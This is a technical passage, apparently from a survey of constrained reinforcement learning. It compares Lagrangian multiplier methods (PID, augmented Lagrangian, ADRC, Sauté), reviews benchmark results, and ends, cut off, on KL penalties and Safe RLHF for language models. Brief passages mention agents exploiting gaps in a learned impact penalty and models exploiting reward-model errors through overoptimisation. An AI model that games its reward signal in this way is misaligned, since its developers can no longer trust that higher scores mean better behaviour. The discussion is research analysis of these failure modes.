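For any x below 2, this is zero only at λ = 1. The policy no longer slows down as its gain flattens, so the curved gain behaves like the linear one. Real gradients are rarely exactly opposite, so some of the damping would usually remain. Still, an agent whose influence and impact nearly coincide should probably not use balancing without a proportional term.

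### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (ρ/2)(J_C − d)².

(For a limit that the agent may stay below, the standard version switches the penalty off once the cost is far enough under budget.) Differentiating gives the policy gradient

g_R − [λ + ρ(J_C − d)]g_C.

With a quadratic penalty, the policy responds to λ plus ρ times the current excess, which is the same as proportional control with K_P = ρ when gradients are exact. Stooke and colleagues argue that their controller is better because the quadratic penalty adds a curvature term to the damping matrix, which could reduce damping. However, the λ in their own matrix already includes the proportional part, and writing that out produces the same term. The methods differ in practice because the controller uses a measured cost to set one number, while the quadratic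 penalty is part of the policy's loss and may rely on a critic.

If the policy trains fully between updates to λ, the augmented Lagrangian solves even the linear example. At a given λ, the best choice is x = 1 + (1 − λ)/ρ, provided this lies between 0 and 2. The usual update then adds ρ(x − 1) to λ, which brings λ to 1, and the next round of training brings x to 1. With ρ = 2 and λ starting at 0, the first round gives x = 1.5, the update raises λ to 1, and the second round gives x = 1.

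Results with neural networks are mixed. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* tests the method on diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step. With the augmented version, the multiplier was steadier and the cost came within its limit sooner. Adding the same penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm whose policy picks actions from a bell curve, gave no consistent improvement. The paper's explanation is that such a simple policy cannot handle the irregular objective that the constraint creates.

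The paper also includes a theorem that the quadratic term leaves the best policy unchanged at the right λ. This seems too strong, because the penalty applies to each action's predicted cost instead of the average cost. Suppose λ is positive, and half the actions are 2 over the limit while the other half are 2 under. The average cost is then exactly at the limit, but for small ρ the policy still incurs an average quadratic penalty of 2ρ. The penalty therefore discourages mixing actions above and below the limit, even though a limit on the average allows it.

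### A multiplier for every state

A budget on average impact lets a robot exceed the average limit in some states if it stays far enough below it in others. Some designers want a limit that holds in every state, which requires a separate multiplier for each state. When states are continuous, a neural network has to compute the multipliers, so λ becomes a function λ(s).

Such networks oscillate more than a single multiplier does. A correction near one hazard can spill over into safe areas nearby, and as the policy moves elsewhere, the network can forget a penalty that it still needs. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method called ALaM to address this. It adds the quadratic penalty, and it replaces gradient updates to the network with ordinary regression. Every 200 policy updates, it computes a target for each sampled state,

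max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the predicted future cost from that state minus a small tolerance. The network then takes five small steps towards these targets. A plain gradient update would push the network's parameters in the right general direction, but the resulting change in λ(s) would depend on the network's structure as well as on the violation.

The tests covered eight simulated driving and locomotion tasks with five random seeds each. ALaM oscillated much less than an ordinary multiplier network and generally combined high reward with low cost. Replacing the regression with gradient updates increased the oscillation, which is fairly direct evidence that the regression reduces it. In a navigation task, the learned multipliers spread further around obstacles as the robot's speed rose, since a fast robot needs more room to brake.

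The convergence proof is less informative because it assumes that the policy trains fully in each round, that the networks are exact, and that the return is concave and the predicted costs convex in the policy. With an impact penalty, F(s) would also be a learned prediction of a quantity that is itself learned, and the regression would copy any error into λ(s).

### Estimating disturbances

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything other than λ that changes the cost's trend, including noise and the policy's own learning, as one unknown disturbance. A small calculation called an observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the controller then adjusts λ to counteract it.

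They also replace the budget with a moving target. If the cost starts at c₀ with no trend, the target after t updates is

d + (c₀ − d)(1 + c_r t)e^(−c_r t),

where c_r sets how fast it tightens. For a cost of 60, a budget of 25 and c_r = 0.1 per update, the target is about 51 after ten updates and 26 after fifty. The controller doesn't have to remove a large excess all at once. An influence-seeking agent may have the opposite experience, because it causes little disturbance before it has learned any skills. Its target would start low and rise, so a small c_r could keep it from exploring.

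Zhang and colleagues describe PID as a special case of their method, but their method is also nearly a special case of PID. After substituting the observer's estimate, they get a rule with proportional, integral and derivative terms, all measured from the moving target, plus a small correction for the target's curvature. The new parts are the target and a way of choosing one gain during training. They prove that their estimate of the disturbance has a smaller error and less lag than an integral controller's, but the proof assumes a simplified model where λ acts directly on the rate at which the cost's trend changes.

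The table shows the percentage of training spent over the cost limit in a task where a simulated racing car must reach goals. PPO and TRPO learn from fresh runs, while DDPG and TD3 reuse old experience.

| Algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The gains were large with PPO and TRPO, though the PPO results varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs. The difference was small with the other two algorithms. In a separate test with PPO, removing the moving target raised the figure from 33% to 65%, and removing the observer's gain raised it to 54%, so both parts seem to help.

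The method is sensitive to one of its gains. As Zhang and colleagues lowered that gain from 1 to 0.1 and then 0.01, the time over the limit fell from 70% to 33% and then 20%. They still call the method robust because every setting they tried beat PID.

### Computing λ from the latest runs

Yu and colleagues drop the running total and compute λ anew from each batch of runs. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation, smooths the response so that λ does not jump between zero and its maximum. Leaving aside its lower and upper limits, λ satisfies

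λ = β(c̄ + m(λ) − d),

where c̄ is the average cost in the batch. The term m(λ) is a second average that gives more weight to runs with a high penalised return, R − λC. A temperature τ controls the weighting. At τ = 1, a run that scores 5 more than another gets about 150 times its weight, so m(λ) is often close to the cost of the best-scoring run. Fifteen steps of a simple search are enough to find λ to within about 0.02 on a range from 0 to 10.

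The penalty starts before the agent reaches its budget. If every run has the same cost c, then λ = β(2c − d), which is positive once c exceeds d/2. With d = 25 and β = 0.1, a cost of 20 gives λ = 1.5 and a cost of 25 gives λ = 2.5.

Without a running total, the final cost need not equal d. In the curved example, x settles at (2 + β)/(1 + 2β), which is 1.25 at β = 0.5, 1 at β = 1, and 0.8 at β = 2. Yu and colleagues prove that the right β makes the result exact, but it depends on the optimal λ, which the engineer doesn't know. They also prove convergence when the policy and λ respond weakly enough to each other. In the curved example with full policy training between updates, this condition requires β below 0.5, which always leaves x over budget. Gradual policy updates can converge at higher values of β.

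The main tests used HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks, each with three difficulty levels, in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. This method was the only one whose average cost met the budget in all 18 settings, and in each setting it earned the most reward of the methods within budget. It earned more reward than human players in six settings. In one setting, it more than doubled PID's reward while using about a quarter of the cost budget. The results for the other methods came from archived runs.

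Yu and colleagues did rerun the ordinary multiplier for two locomotion tasks and recorded how each run behaved.

| Task and method | Time over limit | Average excess | Updates that crossed the limit | Average change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, ordinary | 38.7% | 3.25 | 5.2% | 0.008 |
| Ant, new method | 6.7% | 0.18 | 3.4% | 0.087 |
| Walker, ordinary | 41.7% | 4.90 | 9.0% | 0.012 |
| Walker, new method | 13.0% | 1.41 | 4.0% | 0.115 |

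The new method changed λ about ten times as much per update, but the cost was much steadier, so a smooth λ is a poor goal in itself.

### Keeping some pressure after the policy becomes safe

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a second multiplier, μ, that does not fall, to keep the policy from drifting back over budget as λ falls. For each state in a policy update, the method tries a few small random changes to the policy's action and uses the cost critic to estimate whether any of the resulting actions would be safer. If one is, an extra term pulls the policy towards it with strength μ, and μ rises. If none is, the term switches off but μ keeps its value, so the pull returns at the same strength when the policy next becomes unsafe. The safer action is only a training target, and the agent never executes it in the environment.

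Liu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. With SAC as the underlying algorithm, their method's average final cost ranged from 0 to 14.4, whereas PID exceeded the limit in three tasks. Their method earned more reward than PID in four of the five locomotion tasks (for example, 2,831 against 1,608 for a two-legged walker) but less in all three navigation tasks. The lower reward is consistent with a method that keeps reducing cost after the policy is safe, which leaves part of the budget unused.

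The number of random changes mattered more than Liu and colleagues suggest. For a hopping robot trained with SAC, the final cost was 4.0 with 16 candidate actions (including the original) and 41.9 with 64. In a goal task, 64 candidates gave a reward of 25.6, while 16, 256 and 1,024 all gave about 20. Their defaults, 16 for locomotion and 64 for navigation, gave the better results in these two tests.

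A multiplier μ that never falls is risky when the impact penalty is learned. If the penalty network overestimates impact early in training, μ rises and later corrections to the network cannot lower it. An engineer could reset μ after each major change to the network.

### What each method adds to tune

| Method | Settings beyond those of an ordinary multiplier |
|---|---|
| PID | K_P and K_D, plus how much to smooth the noisy costs behind each |
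| Gradient balancing | How much to smooth the ratio w |
| Augmented Lagrangian | The penalty strength ρ |
| Adaptive learning rates | Constants for the learning-rate rule; the practical version also has K_P and K_D |
| ADRC | c_r and two controller gains |
| ALaM | The growth rate and maximum of ρ, a tolerance, how often to update the network, and how many steps to take |
| Structural Dual Adaptation | β, τ and the maximum λ, in place of a multiplier step size |
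| SGPC | The number and size of the random changes, a charge for moving far from the original action, a step size for μ, and how much of the policy's loss uses the safer action |

PID with K_D = 0 is a sensible first choice because it adds one main setting, which can be roughly estimated from the swings in an ordinary run.

### Diagnosing a run

An engineer should plot the cost, the budget and u for a single run at every update. A smoothed plot can hide the jumps in u that reduce reward.

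**Phase.** The quarter-cycle lag of an ordinary multiplier reveals little. With a proportional term, if the swings repeat every P updates, the lag should be

arctan(K_I P/(2πK_P)).

For K_I = 0.01, K_P = 1 and P = 600, the lag is about 44 degrees. A longer lag means something is delaying the cost signal, such as an old estimate or too much smoothing. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional term with a moving average that kept 95% of its old value at each iteration. This smoothing delays the term by about 11 degrees when P is 600 but by 49 degrees when P is 100, so heavy smoothing weakens damping when the swings are fast.

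With light damping, the oscillation period is proportional to 1/√K_I, so raising K_I fourfold should halve it. If the period stays the same, the cause is probably outside the multiplier, perhaps a cycle in the environment or in the discriminator's training.

The period also gives a starting value for the proportional gain. In the spring equation, the gain that just stops lightly damped swings is approximately

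K_P = K_I P/π.

In the curved example at r = 100, K_I is 0.1 and P is about 630, so the formula gives 20, close to the exact answer of 19. Half that gain still shrinks each swing to about a sixth the size of the opposite swing before it. This rule follows from the equation and has not been tested experimentally. It assumes small steps, fresh cost estimates, and a λ that stays above zero.

**Size.** Under an ordinary multiplier, the swings in λ should be K_I P/(2π) times as large as those in the cost. If λ moves much more than that, it is mostly following noise, and the engineer should lower K_I or average more runs. The change from one peak to the next matters too:

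| Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks shrink slowly | Too little friction | Add a proportional term |
| Peaks stay the same size | No friction, or λ keeps hitting zero or its maximum | Add a proportional term and check the limits on λ |
| Peaks grow | Old cost estimates, steps that are too large, or curvature of the wrong sign | Use the latest cost, then reduce both step sizes |
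| Cost is flat but u jumps between 0 and 1 | K_I is too high | Lower K_I and add a proportional term |
| Cost is flat but well under budget | A biased cost estimate, or a method without a running total | Compare the estimate with fresh runs, or retune β |

If the impact penalty is learned, J_C can also swing because the penalty network is changing. To check this, the engineer can save a fixed set of old runs and rescore them after each update to the network. If their scores rise and fall with J_C, at least part of the swing comes from the measurement. Raising K_P would then make the policy respond more strongly to the network's errors, so the engineer should freeze the network or slow its training before changing any gains.

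## What comparisons on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks show

The people who proposed the damping methods above also ran most of the tests of them. Benchmark studies offer a broader check because they run many methods on the same simulated tasks. They use ordinary safety costs that the simulator can measure exactly, so they are an easier test than most impact penalties would be.

### The benchmark tasks

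Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. In its tasks, a simulated robot moves around a flat arena and earns reward for reaching a series of goals (Goal), pressing the right buttons (Button) or pushing a box to a target (Push). The three robots are Point, which can turn and move forwards or backwards; Car, which has wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer software and added more robots and tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for following a circle but must not cross certain walls. In the velocity tasks, it runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. The number after a task's name is its difficulty level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot doing Goal at level 1.

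The robot violates the constraint when it is in a hazard, which is a marked area of the floor, or touches a forbidden object. The cost of a run is typically the number of time steps with a violation. Runs normally last 1,000 steps and the usual limit on the average cost is 25, so the robot is allowed to be in violation 2.5% of the time, averaged over runs.

The closest thing to an impact penalty is the cost for vases, fragile objects that the robot must not touch or move. But the simulator detects contact directly, so even this cost needs no baseline or learned estimate. The comparisons below report total cost and do not separate out the cost for vases.

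### Learned multipliers against CPO

The 2019 study compared learned multipliers with constrained policy optimization (CPO). *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) recounts that CPO kept its reward high but sacrificed safety, while the multiplier methods gave up reward to limit constraint violations, most clearly on the four-legged robot. Bias against CPO is unlikely to explain this result, because Achiam, who worked on the 2019 study, had also led the work on CPO.

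Ji and colleagues later reran OpenAI's code and compared it with their own library, SafePO. The table shows the final cost divided by the limit of 25, so values above 1 are violations.

| Task | CPO, OpenAI code | CPO, SafePO | PPO with multiplier, OpenAI code | PPO with multiplier, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| CarGoal1 | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| PointButton1 | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
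| PointGoal1 | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

OpenAI's code reproduces the 2019 pattern, with CPO's costs at two to nearly four times the limit. In SafePO, CPO's costs are much lower, and the ranking of the two methods reverses on PointGoal1. The implementation can therefore affect results as much as the method does.

*Lagrangian Methods*, in the OmniSafe library's documentation, warns that results are also sensitive to the initial value and learning rate of the Lagrange multiplier λ. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break its limit. An example in the SafePO library's documentation, also titled *Lagrangian Methods*, starts λ at 0.001 and uses a learning rate of 0.035.

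### Return and cost at fixed weights

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of λ itself. The first version, from October 2025, covers the Point robot on Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1, and a March 2026 revision adds four velocity tasks. For each task, they trained PPO at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per value and 35 million time steps per run, and measured average return and cost over the last 5% of training.

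Return and cost both fell as λ rose, apart from small increases on Push1 and on a task with a one-legged hopping robot. The best λ for a given limit varied between tasks. It rose with difficulty from Circle1 to Goal1 to Button1, but Push1, the hardest of the four, did not fit this pattern. A designer therefore can't predict the best λ from how hard a task looks.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar spread. In a sweep of eight fixed values of λ, the largest that left the agent with more than 75% of its unpenalised return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others. Even on the same type of task, it was 30 for the Point robot and 10 for the Car.

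When Spoor and colleagues plotted return against cost for the first four tasks, the relationship was close to linear, which is the difficult case for a fixed weight. The revised version used more data, and the curves had different shapes. The curve for Button1 stayed nearly straight. On Circle1, return rose steeply until the cost reached about 20 and then levelled off. For the hopping robot, the curve was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

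The hopping robot's curve reflects the policies PPO found, or noise, rather than the best possible trade-off. The best possible curve could not have a dip of this kind, because randomly mixing two policies would fill it in.

A cost limit of 25 therefore restricts some tasks severely and others mildly. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits that fall on steep and flat parts of its curve, such as 20 and 150 for Circle1.

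The weights in these experiments are not completely fixed, because all the runs used gradient balancing. The effective weight on cost is λ|g_R|/|g_C|, which changes during training, so the same λ would have a different effect in a run without balancing.

### Learned multipliers against the best fixed weight

In the first version, Spoor and colleagues trained ordinary multipliers at six cost limits between 10 and 200. The cost approached each limit, and the return matched or exceeded that of the best fixed λ without requiring a search for λ.

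The revision compares the fixed λ chosen from the sweep, ordinary gradient updates, and a multiplier set by a PI controller (PID without the derivative term). The table shows the number of tasks in which the average final cost was within the limit.

| Tasks and limit | Fixed λ | Gradient updates | PI updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four navigation tasks, limit 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Four navigation tasks, limit 25 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
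| Four velocity tasks, limit 25 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Four velocity tasks, limit 400 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total of 16 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

Gradient updates did best by this count, and when they missed the limit, the average cost was at most 11% over it. PI's worst miss was a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, because the ranking changes with the limit even within a single task.

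With a fixed λ, the average cost often fell below the target limit. On Circle1, it was only 4.75 against a limit of 25, which the paper attributes to smoothing in the curve used to choose λ.

Fixing λ did not always make training stable either. In the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, the fixed-λ runs had an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697 between seeds. The two methods that learned λ both had average returns above 3,300, with standard deviations below 75. Feedback through λ can't explain the failed runs, because λ never changed in them.

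Some averages within the limit also include runs that exceeded it. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, PI had an average cost of 16.8 against a limit of 25, but the standard deviation across ten seeds was 28.3. Since costs can't be negative, a spread this wide means at least one seed had a cost of about 60 or more. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

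### Gradient updates against PI updates

The first version examines stability more closely by measuring how often the cost was above the limit of 25 after first reaching it. PI updates reduced this from 44.7% to 17.3% on Circle1 and from 20.8% to 2.2% on Push1, but brought no improvement on Button1. On Goal1, the cost never came down to the limit with PI, so this could not be measured. λ was much steadier with PI on all four tasks, but the cost remained unstable near the limit with both methods.

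This measure favours slow methods because it excludes everything before the cost first reaches the limit. If a multiplier takes most of training to bring the cost down, only the short remainder is counted.

The PI multiplier was very slow. Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting, with K_P and K_I both equal to 0.0001. In the revised version, which lists all the settings, the gradient updates had a step size of 0.035, or 350 times K_I. If the cost stayed 6 above the limit, roughly as it did on Goal1, and λ changed once per batch of 20,000 time steps, the gradient rule as written would raise λ by 1 in about five updates. The PI integral term would need nearly 1,700 updates, almost the whole run.

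The proportional term was also too weak to have much effect. By the rule of thumb given earlier, K_P = K_I P/π, a proportional gain equal to K_I stops only swings that repeat about every three updates, and slower swings need a larger gain. The steadier λ therefore probably came mainly from the small integral gain, and these results are weak evidence of how well a properly tuned proportional term would work. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the disturbance-rejecting multiplier, argue that PID needs retuning for each environment, which would make a single setting an unfair test.

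### Larger comparisons

Ji and colleagues compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments and concluded that PID control reduces oscillation. They based this on PPO, which spent less of its training at strongly unsafe costs with a PID multiplier than with an ordinary one. Training reward was similar with both.

Their results table is less favourable to PID. It lists 20 navigation tasks, with costs as multiples of the limit and rewards as fractions of what PPO earned without a constraint. The first column of counts below shows how many tasks had a cost within the limit, and the second shows how many of those had a reward of at most a tenth of unconstrained PPO's.

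| Method | Within the limit | Within the limit but almost no reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary multiplier | 14 | 6 |
| PPO, PID multiplier | 9 | 6 |
| TRPO, ordinary multiplier | 8 | 0 |
| CPO | 8 | 1 |

PID met the limit less often than the ordinary multiplier, and in two-thirds of the tasks where it met the limit, the agent had learned almost nothing useful. For instance, the Doggo robot trained with PID had zero cost and zero reward on Goal. A count of safe outcomes alone would include this collapse as a success. TRPO with an ordinary multiplier met fewer limits but never collapsed in this way.

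On the six velocity tasks, PID and CPO met the limit every time. Ji and colleagues link the greater oscillation on navigation tasks to their random layouts, which make the cost vary a lot from run to run. The team also found that, compared with CPO, PPO with an ordinary multiplier spent more of its training both far over the limit and far under it.

*GUARD*, by Zhao and colleagues, makes a more controlled comparison. Every method uses the same underlying algorithm (TRPO), network size and training procedure, so differences should come mainly from how each method handles cost. The methods with learned multipliers were generally safest but earned less reward on complex robots, while CPO again earned more reward but was less safe. More joints did not consistently make the problem harder. For example, the multiplier methods had trouble learning to move robot arms but reached a steady, mediocre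 reward with low cost on legged robots.

*GUARD* also includes a version in which a network computes a multiplier for each state. This version earned reward more consistently across robots than a single multiplier did, but its safety cost was higher, particularly on the Swimmer and Ant robots. When Zhao and colleagues replaced stationary hazards with ones that chase the robot, the gap in cost between the ordinary multiplier and a logarithmic barrier widened, so easy constraints can make methods look more alike than they are.

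### A cost limit of zero

In *GUARD*, the target cost is zero for every method, and CPO and multiplier methods rarely achieve it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also used a limit of zero on the Push tasks in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*. They trained four seeds per method and evaluated each final policy over 50 runs. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average cost.

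| Task | PPO with multiplier | TRPO with multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 0%, 8.3 | 8%, 1.4 | 77%, 5.0 |
| CarPush1 | 2%, 2.3 | 11%, 3.6 | 83%, 14.4 |
| AntPush1 | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 2%, 9.4 |
| PointPush2 | 3%, 4.8 | 2%, 4.7 | 40%, 27.4 |
| CarPush2 | 1%, 54.0 | 0%, 7.3 | 38%, 41.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rates of the multiplier methods to training instability. Their own method succeeded in 57% to 88% of runs on these tasks, with an average cost below 0.5. In their method, a planner finds a path around the obstacles and the learned policy only chooses where to go next, so training needs no cost term. The planner needs information about roughly where the obstacles are and which objects the robot may touch.

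The multiplier update suggests a more specific explanation. When d = 0, the update becomes

λ ← λ + ηJ_C,

and since J_C is never negative, λ can only rise. With η = 0.035 and an average cost of just 1 per run, λ gains 35 over 1,000 updates. If the algorithm also divides the policy gradient by 1 + λ, as in SafePO's example, the reward gradient is left with less than 3% of its original weight. There is no oscillation here, just a steady collapse towards caution. The duality theorem described earlier doesn't apply either, because it requires a policy that is strictly within the budget, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

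This fits the Ant robot, which ended up with no successes and no cost, but not PPO on CarPush2, where the agent almost never succeeded and still had a cost of 54. In a second evaluation, in which runs continued after a success, the same agent and task had a cost of only 4.2. Hardly any runs succeeded, so continuing after a success can't explain much of the difference, but a few runs with very high costs in the first evaluation might.

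An impact limit of zero would be even harsher, because almost any useful action changes something. A small positive limit at least lets λ fall when the agent's impact is below it.

### What an average cost hides

One test in *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses a double pendulum, where balancing the pendulum well tends to bring it into a forbidden range of angles. CPO and TRPO with a multiplier, which were given a limit on average cost, produced policies that pursued reward from some starting positions and safety from others. These policies met the limit on average, but their cost varied widely between runs.

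The same paper reports how cost was distributed in a Car Goal task. The 90% quantile is the cost that 90% of runs stay at or below, and the 99% quantile is defined the same way.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
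| Multiplier on the worst runs | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID had a lower mean cost than the ordinary multiplier but a higher 99% quantile. A plot of average cost would make the agent look steady and safe, even though about one run in ten had a cost of 48 or more. If the cost counted broken vases, the workshop's owner would care more about the bad runs than the average.

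Sootla and colleagues set the budget at about the average cost of the unconstrained agent, so PID, which limits the average, had almost nothing to do, and these figures do not show that it failed at its task. The data also come from training, not a finished policy, and the environment is simplified, with a fixed unsafe region near the goal. The comparison does show that a limit on the mean cost can leave the tail of the distribution unchanged.

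The fourth method in the table limits conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs. It removed most of the high-cost tail here but did not work in a robot arm task.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Sauté avoids the multiplier altogether. It gives the agent an extra input b, the budget it has left in the current run, and changes the reward when that budget runs out. If c_t is the cost at step t, and leaving out discounting, the rules are

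b₀ = d, b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t,

reward = the usual reward if b_t ≥ 0, and −n otherwise.

Suppose the workshop robot may disturb up to two objects per run, so its remaining budget b starts at 2. After it knocks over a wrench, b falls to 1, and the robot can respond by moving more carefully. A third disturbance would make b negative, and the robot would then receive −n at every remaining step. An ordinary policy doesn't observe b, so it has to behave the same way in a given position whether the robot has used none of its budget or all of it.

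With b in the state, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can solve. The policy doesn't have to keep adapting to a changing λ. Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and some policy has a finite total penalty, the best policy stays within budget with probability one. In practice n must be finite. They also prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows, but this gives no guarantee for any particular finite n.

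n seems to matter much less than λ. On the double pendulum with a budget of 40, the average cost stayed between 37.6 and 38.4 as n varied from 0 to 100,000, and the average reward stayed between about 72 and 84. Even n = 0 worked fairly well, probably because the agent lost all further reward once it went over budget. Very large values produced a few more bad runs, which the paper attributes to numerical problems.

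Removing b from the input while keeping the changed reward made the double-pendulum agent too cautious, so it left much of its budget unused and earned less reward. Including b also lets a designer change the budget after training. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

Sauté also has drawbacks. In Car Goal it earned about 5% less reward than the unconstrained agent and used almost none of its safety budget. In a similar task with the Point robot, most runs earned as much reward as runs with an ordinary multiplier, but in a few the agent put safety ahead of reaching the goal. Each extra constraint adds another input, which may slow learning, and the method does nothing to prevent violations while the agent is learning. Sootla and colleagues also acknowledge that multipliers may need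 less training data.

None of these studies tested Sauté on influence-seeking agents, but its definition suggests two difficulties. The first is that Sauté requires costs to arrive during the run and never be negative. AUP's penalty at each step meets this condition. A count of objects out of place at the end of a skill does not, because the agent learns the total too late to react, and an agent that tidied up would need some of its budget back.

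The second difficulty is that a discriminator given b can easily tell two skills apart when one uses more of the budget, so the agent earns influence reward for doing different amounts of damage. A designer should give b to the policy and the critic but not to the discriminator.

### Reporting a stability test

A fair comparison needs plots of individual runs, because averaging ten seeds can make swings look about three times smaller (√10 ≈ 3.2). The researcher should also state how many seeds finished over the limit, since readers need some algebra to work this out from the mean and standard deviation on HalfCheetah.

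Violations during training need to be measured in two ways. The total excess cost, summed from the first update onward, shows how much harm a robot learning in the real world would have done. The share of time over the limit after the method first reaches it shows whether the cost settled, but this share is meaningful only alongside the number of updates the method took to reach the limit.

The final policy needs separate evaluation on fresh runs. Evaluating the last several saved policies too would show whether training happened to stop at a good point in a swing. The agent should choose actions the same way in evaluation as in deployment. Yang and colleagues used the average action instead of sampling from the policy, which is reasonable if the real robot will do the same. But always taking the most likely action in evaluation would give misleading results for a policy that has to act randomly,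 such as the best one in the two-action bandit.

Reports should include high quantiles of cost as well as the mean, and estimating them takes many runs. A sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, and the chance falls to 5% with 300 runs. Many recent papers still rely on averages. Yu and colleagues, for example, judge their method mainly by whether its mean cost meets the budget, although they also usefully record how often training crossed the limit.

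The budget has to be low enough that an unconstrained agent would exceed it, and testing several budgets makes the results less likely to depend on a lucky choice. A comparison should try the same number of settings for each method and report every result, so that readers can see whether a method works across a wide range of settings or only at one.

If the impact penalty is learned, the researcher should also score the final runs with a measure the agent never trained on, such as a direct count of damaged objects, to catch agents that exploit gaps in the penalty. The researcher should report the task reward or number of distinguishable skills alongside that score, because an agent that does nothing would pass every other test.

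## Reward and penalty in language model training

Developers of language models face a similar conflict. They train a model to give helpful answers or complete tasks, and penalise it for producing harmful text or for drifting from the model they started with. Their methods come mostly from safe reinforcement learning. Neither penalty is an impact penalty, because neither measures the model's effect on the world. The first scores text, and the second measures how much the model has changed.

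### Helpfulness, harm and drift

The policy is now the language model, which gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its safety variants use two learned scores and a measure of drift:

- A reward model is a network that scores how helpful a response is, after training on people's choices between pairs of responses.
- A cost model scores how harmful a response is, and also learns from people's comparisons.
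- The KL divergence from the starting model, π_ref, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the trained model's own responses.

Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward R minus β times this divergence, where β is a fixed weight. The best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(R(x, y)/β).

At β = 0.5, for example, if response A scores one point higher than response B, the optimal policy multiplies the initial ratio of A's probability to B's by e², or about 7.4. Only one policy is optimal, so the KL penalty removes the ties that make fixed weights unreliable in the linear example.

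The KL penalty is a poor substitute for an impact penalty. Suppose an agent that types commands deletes someone's files in 1% of runs, and training raises this to 2%. The damage doubles, but the change adds only about 0.004 to the KL divergence.

The KL penalty also does not stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that training hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually make responses worse, as judged by a more accurate measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) adds that the KL penalty alone has not been enough to prevent this.

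### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) puts a separate constraint on harm, with a learned multiplier. Annotators ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The harmlessness rankings alone would determine only the differences between the responses' harm scores, or costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well, so a limit on cost would have no fixed meaning. Training on the safety labels as well sets the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero.

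The objective is to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every response, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. If the limit on the average is zero, nine responses with a cost of −2 can offset one with a cost of 18.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Generate responses to a batch of prompts.
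2. Score them with the reward and cost models, and include the KL penalty.
3. Update the language model with PPO to increase (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ).
4. Update a moving average of the cost, and use it to adjust λ.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the division by 1 + λ, the same rescaling that Stooke and colleagues used. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, writes the multiplier update as

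ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C,

where J_C is measured from the limit and α is a step size. This keeps λ above zero, but it also makes λ slow to recover from a low value, because each update changes λ by about αλ²J_C. With α = 0.1 and a cost that stays 1 over the limit, λ takes about 90 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1 and only about ten more to come close to 10. A model that has been safe for a long time could therefore drift well over its limit before the penalty responds, and the penalty could then overshoot.

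*Safe RLHF-V* also puts the KL penalty into both the reward and the cost. If k is the KL penalty and both terms include it in full, the combined score is

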